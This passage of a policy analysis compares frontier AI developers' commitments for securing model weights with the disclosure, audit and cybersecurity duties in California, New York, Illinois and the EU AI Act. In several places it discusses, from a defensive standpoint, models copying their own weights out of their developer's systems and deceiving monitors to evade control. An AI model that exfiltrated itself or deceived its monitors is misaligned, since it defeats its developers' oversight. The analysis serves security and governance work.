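The reasoning about weapons assumes that whoever steals the weights will also use them. A terrorist group may be unable to break into Google, but a criminal gang that can might sell the weights or publish them. Google DeepMind's case for 2+ on cyberattacks is more of a trade-off, since the company accepts that states may want such a model but judges that stopping them would hold back innovation too much.

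In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised the first three rows from level 2 to 2+, to protect against insiders and non-state groups. It uses the word "recommend" for these levels, which it presents as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and adds that its own security may often be better. Frontier Risk's commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, overstates the change by treating it as a commitment to higher security.

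The recommendation still has some influence inside the company. Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model that has crossed one of these thresholds acceptable, for both further development and release, if the model's weights have the recommended level of security. But it can also accept the risk if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

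Suppose a Google DeepMind model can automate a whole research team, and its weights have only level 3 protection. If two rivals have similar models at level 3, Google DeepMind can carry on without adding protection, and the rivals could cite Google DeepMind's security to justify their own. If no rival has such a model, Google DeepMind can't make that comparison and would need another reason to carry on.

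Google DeepMind also relies on RAND's security levels to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. It acknowledges that RAND did not design them for this purpose, but uses them because it knows of no more useful reference.

### OpenAI's required controls

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

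OpenAI says it "will require" a set of security practices for High models. Staff may access only the systems and data they need for their jobs, and must log in with multifactor authentication from managed devices. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. A team watches for incidents around the clock, and outside auditors regularly check the controls. These requirements take effect during a High model's development, before its release.

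These are mostly the practices of a well-run technology company. OpenAI says they should protect against "external and internal adversaries" but doesn't indicate how capable those adversaries might be. It names no RAND level, and the practices are compatible with either SL2 or SL3.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called this disappointing. It wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to withstand and those it did not, as Anthropic had done. It also asked for a record of security incidents and for testable statements, such as that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its audits periodically, but a summary can omit those details. OpenAI said it added the list of practices to explain how it expected to develop more dangerous models safely, and the list does so in outline.

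OpenAI's commitment for Critical models is the most strongly worded of the three companies'. It will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI had to apply its safety framework in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI said it was adding encryption and other protection for weights, isolating its test environments and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Other work on the model continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing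 cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later many training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was on hold. The company had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. Its new monitoring of models' behaviour added about a fifth to the computing power used by the work it monitored.

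In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier, and it released Astra on 3 September.

This is the best public evidence that a conditional promise can change what a developer does. OpenAI delayed valuable work because a model had come close to a threshold the company had written down more than a year earlier. The delay is weaker evidence that the promise protected the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, mentions stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. OpenAI did not specify in either September announcement which thieves those measures should stop. Most of the measures it described were meant to contain the model or prevent users from misusing it. They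 may help against a model that tries to copy itself out, but they were not meant to stop a spy with an employee's credentials.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced in mid-August that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later it designated Astra under the 2025 thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the planned revision to Astra's results. OpenAI said progress on its upcoming models called for a broader approach, covering monitoring and alignment throughout training.

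### Promises, recommendations and aspirations

These frameworks contain promises, recommendations and aspirations, sometimes in adjoining columns of one table. A promise commits the company to do something, a recommendation is advice that the company may or may not follow itself, and an aspiration is a goal it can miss without breaking a commitment. The comparison below covers roughly similar capabilities, although each company sets its thresholds differently.

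| Capability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with little expertise make known biological weapons | Promise: "will maintain" ASL-3 protections | Recommendation: level 2+ | Promise: "will require" High controls |
| Helping experts make novel ones | Promise: at least ASL-3. Recommendation: roughly SL4 | No separate threshold | Promise: "halt" until a Critical standard exists |
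| Serious help with cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Recommendation: level 2+ | Promise: High controls, then "halt" at Critical |
| Automating AI research | Aspiration: unprecedented security through research. Recommendation: roughly SL4 | Recommendation: level 4, across the whole field | Promise: "halt" until a Critical standard exists |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe strong security most clearly, by naming SL4, but they only recommend that level and do not promise to meet it. OpenAI makes a firm promise about its most dangerous models, but it can decide for itself what the standard is and when it has met it.

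The triggers for automated research also differ. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is met when developing a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic's threshold could be crossed but not OpenAI's, even if the two companies' models were equally worth stealing.

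Other developers promise less or give less detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compiles passages from 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the four large companies considered here, Microsoft and xAI specify the kinds of attackers they plan for in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft says it will secure high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's definition of SL3. For critical-risk models, it promises its highest level of security but says the necessary practices still need work. xAI's standard is to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which excludes intelligence services.

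Meta and Amazon name only security controls. Meta would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team. For a critical-risk model, it would stop development, limit access to a few experts, and protect against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta could cite commercial practicability to excuse almost any shortfall. Amazon describes the security features of its cloud computing service, such as encryption and hardware that isolates one customer's work from another's. None of the four uses RAND's numbered levels.

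The documents that regulators enforce may also differ from these policies. Anthropic handles requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework.

### Why the highest levels depend on rivals and governments

A thief needs only one powerful model and will probably steal it from the developer with the worst security. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 50% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If one developer spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 10%, the total falls only to about 94%. If all five cut their risk to 10%, it falls to about 41%. Google DeepMind likewise says that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies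 them.

The calculation holds only if the models are interchangeable. When one developer is well ahead, nobody can steal an equivalent model elsewhere, so whether the capability spreads depends on that developer's own security. The leading developer therefore has the weakest case for waiting for others.

Anthropic promises to pause in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

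The most likely case seems to fall between those two, with several developers close together and at least one having poor or unknown security. Anthropic does not promise to pause in that case, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in. Without independent assessments of developers' security, a developer would find it hard to get strong evidence about all of its rivals.

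OpenAI's exception is narrower than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind needs only to match other developers, and does not promise to announce that it has relied on the comparison.

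A company trying to reach SL4 or SL5 must defend against states, and may need its own government's help. Governments could also reduce the number of attackers. Anthropic would base the required security level on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and says developers within such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats. An agreement between two states could therefore lower the security their companies need, if each state trusted the other to keep it.

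Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models, and whether each case is good enough. If this is done through national regulation, it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers do not gain by choosing the most lenient country. It suggests that, until then, standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work under voluntary arrangements.

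## The duty to describe in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each list ten topics that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. The seventh, worded identically in all three states, requires the developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

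The California Legislature wrote that clause in 2025, and New York and Illinois adopted it. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a first version of the RAISE Act that December, but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's closely, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted).

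### What the clause covers

The clause concerns practices, meaning what a developer does, and not how well they work. It names no attacker, control or security level.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This is a reason to leave the standard open, and a good argument against writing a list of controls into a statute. It is a weaker argument against a standard like RAND's SL3, which sets out which attackers to stop and lets the developer choose the controls.

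None of the three laws defines "cybersecurity", so a developer might argue that the term excludes guards and staff vetting and leave them out of its framework, even though RAND's list of attack techniques includes physical entry and bribery. The developer could not easily leave out insiders altogether, because the clause mentions "internal" parties.

The laws define a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. Read literally, this definition excludes the weights of a copy saved before training passes 10^26 operations. It probably also excludes those of a small model that the developer trained on a large one's answers, even if the small model is dangerous.

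The clause covers tampering and theft but not unauthorised use. An intruder who runs a model on the developer's own servers neither alters the weights nor moves them. The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission seem to have done something similar. A framework could satisfy the clause without describing any defence against such use.

It is doubtful whether a model that copies its own weights counts as a "party". That danger fits better under another of the ten topics, catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, which includes the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

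The framework must also cover other topics relevant to weight security: how the developer incorporates national and international standards, sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards when a model crosses them, and uses outsiders to assess whether those safeguards work. A developer could use these descriptions to tie stricter security to more dangerous capabilities, as the voluntary frameworks do, or it could describe a single set of practices for every model.

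### A model sold only through an interface

Developers sell access to many of their best models only through an interface, without handing over the weights. Whether the clause covers those weights depends on the meaning of "unreleased", which none of the laws defines.

A developer could argue that the duty to describe how it secures unreleased model weights does not cover models that customers can reach only through an interface. When a developer launches a new model of this kind, it must still publish a transparency report that gives the model's "release date". On this reading, the model's weights are no longer unreleased after launch.

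Weights are best understood as unreleased until the developer lets the public download them, even if the model has already launched. In the clause, "unreleased" describes the weights and not the model, and the legislatures didn't use "deploy", their defined term for making a model available to others. It would also be strange if a developer could stop describing its security on the day of the launch, when the weights are as dangerous to lose as they were the day before. The California Legislature directed that its act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which should lead a court to reject a reading that ends the duty at launch.

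On that understanding, weights that a developer has placed with a cloud company also count as unreleased. But the framework only has to describe the developer's own approach, so it may contain little about the cloud company's practices.

### A one-sentence description

Suppose a framework's only sentence on securing model weights is "We use industry-standard cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders."

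In California and Illinois, a developer must describe how it "approaches" weight security. A single, very general sentence arguably does so, but an attorney general could answer that it only restates the topic and that the developer has therefore failed to publish a compliant document. The statutes set no standard for how much description is enough. If the developer added that it encrypts the weights and requires two people to approve each session of access to them, it would probably comply, although a reader still could not tell which attackers those practices would stop.

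New York requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each topic. A single sentence is not detailed in the ordinary sense, so the example would probably not comply. "Handles" also suggests current practice, while "approaches" could refer to a general philosophy or a plan.

A developer that wants to publish a single framework for all three states will have to write it to New York's standard, so from January 2027 New York's wording may determine how much detail readers in California get.

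### Doing what the framework says

A large frontier developer must publish its framework, implement it and comply with it. Failing to do so can bring a penalty even if nobody steals the developer's weights. A theft is not a violation if the developer followed its framework.

This makes the difference between promises, recommendations and aspirations legally important. The attorney general can enforce a statement such as "we will store weights only on dedicated servers". A developer that "aims" to do so, or "recommends" that the whole industry do so, can fall short without clearly breaching its framework. The one-sentence description protects a developer in the same way, because it contains almost nothing specific enough to breach.

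The laws also forbid frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to statements in the framework itself, so both could apply to a blog post or an interview.

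The first ban can apply to weight security because the laws count storage as a possible source of catastrophic risk. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A developer that lies about how safely it stores a model capable of helping with a biological weapon is therefore probably lying about its management of catastrophic risk.

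A defence covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive says that all the company's weights are on secure servers, relying on a recent and careful inventory that missed a copy on a researcher's laptop. The defence would probably succeed, but it would probably fail if nobody had taken an inventory, however sincere the executive was.

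The defence covers only statements. If the developer promised in its framework to keep weights off laptops, the laptop copy breaches the framework even though the executive's statement was honest and reasonable. The developer's good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

### Lowering the stated level

A developer that has committed to SL4 for its most capable models in its framework may later lower that commitment to SL3. It must publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the laws set no test for the justification, so it would be enough to say that SL4 costs too much.

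The developer may not give a false reason for the change. If it publicly says it made the change because the threat declined, but its internal messages show that it was only saving money, the justification is probably a misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

A developer that weakens its security in March and amends its framework in May has failed to comply with the framework in between. The case is less clear if the developer adopts a new framework on 1 March, weakens its security the same day, and publishes the new text on 30 March, within the 30-day period. For four weeks, its website shows a framework it no longer follows. The statutes do not settle whether this is a violation. The developer would argue that the 30 days exist for exactly this purpose, and the attorney general would argue that the published version binds the developer until the developer replaces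 it.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before first applying it to a model. If the standard had been part of a framework required by these laws, they would have allowed the change but required Anthropic to publish its reasons by a deadline, with a penalty for giving false ones. They would also have guaranteed the public a dated record of the change, which a purely voluntary policy doesn't.

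### What a developer may redact

A full account of weight security could help a thief. All three laws therefore let a developer redact the documents it publishes where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without causing the harm the redaction is meant to prevent. It must keep the full text for five years.

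Some redactions are easy to justify. If thieves knew how much outgoing data triggers an alarm, they could stay just below that amount, and if they had a list of the staff with access, they would know whom to bribe. It is harder to justify hiding whether a developer requires two people to approve access, a control that RAND publicly recommended in 2024. The case for redacting the class of attacker that the security is meant to stop falls between these. If a developer admitted that its security is meant to stop only criminals, the public would learn a great deal, but so would a foreign intelligence service choosing its next target.

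"Necessary" is a strict standard, but in California and New York nobody outside the company routinely sees the full text to check whether a redaction meets it. The attorney general could seek that text in a lawsuit, which is presumably one reason for the five-year rule.

A developer can also avoid the redaction rules by writing one general sentence instead of a detailed paragraph. Readers can see where a paragraph has been blacked out, and the developer has to explain the redaction, but a general sentence contains nothing to redact. New York makes this harder by requiring detail, while California's wording allows it.

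California's act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a defence contract prohibited a developer from disclosing how it stores the weights of a model built for the military, the developer might not have to describe that storage.

### Penalties and enforcement

The main differences between the three laws are in how they are enforced:

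| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
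| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. None of the laws explains how to count violations. If a developer goes six months without a control it promised in its framework, a court might find one violation or one per model, and the total penalty could differ greatly.

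The penalty provisions in the three acts apply only to large frontier developers, not to smaller companies that fail to report a critical safety incident or make a false statement about catastrophic risk.

The acts provide for fines and do not expressly empower the attorney general to order a developer to secure its weights better.

### Employees who report violations

Without an audit, California's attorney general has few ways to learn that a developer has not followed its framework. The most promising is a report from an employee.

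The California Legislature barred frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who make certain reports, and from using contracts or policies to silence them. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. If a developer promised in its framework that two people would approve every session with the weights, then abandoned that rule, a covered employee could report the violation without having to show that anyone was in danger.

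The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not get to see it.

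The rules of proof favour the employee. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, has to show only that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award the employee legal fees and order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

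A researcher who happens to see weights on a colleague's laptop may not be a covered employee, because risk management isn't part of the researcher's job. California's general whistleblower law still protects such employees when they report violations.

The Illinois General Assembly gave covered employees similar protections, though without California's special rules of proof. It also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

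### Weights stolen and nobody hurt

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of Larkfield, the invented developer, and Larkfield finds out a month later. As far as anyone knows, the thieves have not used the model to hurt anyone. Larkfield has to report the theft to the state only if it is a "critical safety incident". The three laws define four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
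- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The theft does not meet the first definition because nobody has been hurt. It does not meet the second either, even though Larkfield's weights might be worth over $1 billion and the laws count intangible property, though not any fall in the value of Larkfield's shares. A catastrophic risk has to involve the model helping with a weapon, acting criminally on its own or evading control, and spies who copy a file have not made the model do any of these. The third also requires death or injury, and the fourth requires deception by the model.

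Larkfield therefore has no duty under these laws to report the theft. The shorter 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. It would not apply here even if Larkfield thought the thieves were about to use the model in an attack.

If Larkfield's model had instead deceived its monitors and copied itself out, Larkfield would have to report the incident, provided it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody had been hurt. So the laws can require a developer to report a model's escape but not a spy's theft of the same file, although the stolen copy could be just as dangerous.

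Some harm requirement makes sense for the first definition, because without one a developer would have to report every time an employee opened a file of weights without permission. The legislatures could have avoided that problem by dropping the harm requirement only for exfiltration. The whistleblower chapter of California's act has a wider definition that includes theft of weights resulting in property damage or loss, but it only helps determine which employees the chapter covers and does not widen the duty to report.

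Other duties still apply to Larkfield. If the thieves succeeded because Larkfield had neglected a practice in its framework, it has violated the law and could be fined. It must not publicly claim that its weights have never left its control. If someone later uses the stolen copy to injure people, the theft becomes reportable once Larkfield discovers the connection, though that may be hard to trace. The three acts also leave other laws in force, and one might require Larkfield to disclose the theft sooner.

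Even when a developer reports a theft, the public may learn little about it. The reports are exempt from public records laws. California's emergency services office will publish an annual summary from January 2027, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2028 and 2029, but these summaries must anonymise and aggregate information about incidents.

The gap may last longer in California than in New York or Illinois. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The annual reports in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of the law.

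### What the Illinois auditor certifies

From January 2028, the Illinois act requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section that contains the framework duty. A company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

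The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. These restrictions are sensible because an auditor's file on how a developer protects its weights would be valuable to thieves.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, explains any material deviations, recommends ways to improve compliance, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

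In Illinois, the auditor has to check both that the developer has a framework and that it follows it, because the section requires compliance. The section also contains the redaction rules, so an auditor who has read the full text can judge whether the redactions were necessary. Neither California nor New York provides for that check. If the framework has only one sentence on weight security, the auditor has to decide whether that sentence counts as a description.

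The auditor does not certify that the security is good enough. Larkfield, for example, lets an approved researcher read its whole file of weights, so a single disgruntled researcher could copy it. Larkfield could still pass the audit if its framework accurately describes the approval process and does not promise an interface that resists copying. The auditor might mention the danger when assessing internal controls, but the act does not require this. The recommendations are also about ensuring compliance, not stopping attackers.

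The choice of auditor may also limit what the audit finds. The act calls for experience with people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models" but does not specifically require expertise in computer security. A specialist in testing models for dangerous behaviour may know little about protecting a data centre. The auditor also has a right to see materials but not to test the developer's systems by attacking them, though it could ask for the results of attacks the developer had already commissioned.

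Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency. The General Assembly did not require the developer to give either the full version. The public might therefore learn that the auditor found a material deviation in weight security without learning what it was. Knowing that there was a deviation would still be useful to the attorneys general of California and New York if the developer used the same framework in all three states.

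A future federal rule could displace the Illinois duties, because the act directs the state agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers may follow instead. The federal text must have equivalent incident reporting and audits, and be meant to deal with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. These conditions don't mention model weights. A developer would count as complying with the whole Illinois act to the extent that it met the requirements of the designated text. The corresponding provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting.

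### New York's power to add rules

Of the three states, only New York gives an agency a general power to make rules under its act. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, may adopt rules as needed to implement the act. It may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would help with safety and transparency, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

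The office could use this power to fill some gaps in the law. It could define what describing weight security "in detail" means, for example by requiring each developer to name the class of attacker it plans for. It could probably also require developers to report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt, since this would be an additional reporting requirement. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule that every developer must reach SL3, because setting a minimum level of security would go well beyond implementing a duty to describe.

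Governor Hochul has said New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to a September report by Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The power to require more reporting and publication does not obviously cover such safeguards, so the state might need a new law to require them.

By mid-November the office had opened the registration that the act requires of large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). To register, a developer must disclose its owners, addresses and contacts, and any other information the office asks for. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act.

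## The duty of adequate protection in the European Union

Developers comply with the EU's rules largely by writing frameworks and reports, but Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act also requires the developer of a model with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An honest description of weak security can satisfy the state laws, but in the EU it would be evidence that the developer had broken the law.

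CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three other duties in Article 55(1): evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents. Systemic risk is, roughly, large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the states', and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers.

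The Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, so a model that a developer uses purely for its own research falls outside it, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out. This is a serious gap for weight security, because that model may be the developer's best and the one a thief most wants. The state laws have no such gap, because they require a developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights even if it never sells the model.

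### The Code of Practice as one way to comply

CSET calls the Act relatively vague about how developers should carry out these duties. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would.

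CSET and AI Frontiers probably overstate this benefit when they call it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer that follows the Code is following the law. The Commission describes the benefit more modestly, and the drafters wrote in the preamble to the third draft that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that doesn't sign the Code must still provide adequate protection and demonstrate this by other means. Such a developer can't ignore the Code entirely, because the Code is the best available guide to what regulators will expect.

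Commitment 6 of the Code's safety and security chapter contains the rules on weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. Signatories commit to adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's life, so that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable.

Commitment 6 is broader than the state laws' clause on weights in two respects. It covers unauthorized use of a model even if nobody copies the weights, which seems to be what happened with Claude Mythos Preview. It also applies until the developer releases the weights for public download or securely deletes them. It therefore clearly covers a model that customers can reach only through an interface, whereas under the state laws it is debatable whether such a model counts as "unreleased".

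### The Security Goal

Each signatory must first define a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors", and must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. Under the Code's glossary, a list following the word "including" is a minimum, so a signatory can't leave out criminals or its own staff, though it can add other attackers.

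The glossary defines non-state external threats in the same terms RAND uses for a cybercrime syndicate at OC3, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars.

The definition of insider threats is broader than RAND's. It covers hostile operations by anyone with access to sensitive resources, including senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy themselves out. It also covers accidental leaks. Because it doesn't limit an insider's skill or backing, it seems to include an employee who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. A developer whose security goal doesn't mention states would still have to protect against that employee.

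Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, concluded that the final Code requires "essentially" SL3 without naming it (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). He is right about which attackers a signatory must defend against, but the Code is less clear about how reliably the signatory must stop them. A system at RAND's SL3 can likely thwart them, while the Code requires measures that "meet" the goal and leave an acceptable risk, without giving a probability of success.

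Campos contrasted the Code's minimum with Anthropic's narrowed ASL-3 standard, which left out sophisticated insiders. A Security Goal with the same exclusion would fall below that minimum. Anthropic has signed the Code, but the Security Goal in its separate compliance documents may cover more than ASL-3.

### The measures in Appendix 4

Signatories must then adopt appropriate measures to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the chapter. Each entry pairs an objective with at least one measure for achieving it. The table gives examples.

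| Area | Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Prevent unauthorised access to the network | Multifactor login, strong passwords and a separate network for guests |
| Stored weights | Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Stored weights | Prevent access in storage and in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a dedicated security chip |
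| Access to weights in use | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation of each person and program, checked at least every six months |
| Access to weights in use | Reduce the risk of copying | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Isolated environments such as virtual machines |
| Assurance | Test the defences against insiders | Periodic tests of employees' integrity |

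Appendix 4 does not match RAND's list of controls for any security level. It includes integrity tests and, "as appropriate", encryption of weights in use, both of which RAND introduces at SL4. But it omits several of RAND's SL3 controls, such as dedicated machines for storing weights, approval by a second person, and two independent layers of security. A developer that adopts everything in the appendix may therefore still be below SL3.

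A signatory that meets the appendix may still breach the Code, because the appendix is only a minimum. If the attackers in its Security Goal could still easily get through, the signatory needs further measures. Larkfield, the invented developer whose approved researchers can read its entire weights file, could pass an Illinois audit but would probably fail under the Code, because its Security Goal has to cover insiders.

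A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, perhaps because the listed one doesn't suit its infrastructure. For example, it could keep its encryption keys in a different kind of tamper-resistant device. But it could not drop encryption to save money, because nothing would then achieve the objective.

The appendix's qualifications may weaken it more than the right to substitute does. A signatory needs regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The signatory initially judges this itself, but companies with inadequate expertise may be the least likely to realise it.

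### Staging and the exemption for weaker models

A signatory may introduce the measures in stages as a model's capabilities increase. A copy saved early in training, when the model can do very little, needs less protection than the finished model. Because the stages depend on capability rather than dates, a developer with a highly capable model can't use this provision to postpone a measure.

A model is entirely exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Protecting such a model would achieve little, since a thief could get a better one for free. As open models improve, more of a developer's older models will become exempt, even if the developer never releases their weights.

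The Code doesn't specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. Suppose a closed model is worse than an open one at mathematics and coding but gives better help with biological weapons. If "inferior" means inferior on average, the closed model is exempt, even though stealing it would give a terrorist better help than the open model does. The drafters instructed signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. That favours a stricter reading, in which a model is exempt only if the open model at least matches it in every dangerous capability.

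The exemption also applies regardless of what else a thief might learn from the weights, such as an architecture that the weak model shares with a much stronger one.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, gets a Model Report for each model. On security, the report must describe:

- the Security Goal;
- every security measure the developer has implemented;
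- how those measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's 2024 report;
- why any substitute for a measure in Appendix 4 achieves the same objective.

The signatory must also include any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it to. For its most capable models, it must generally send an updated report at least every six months.

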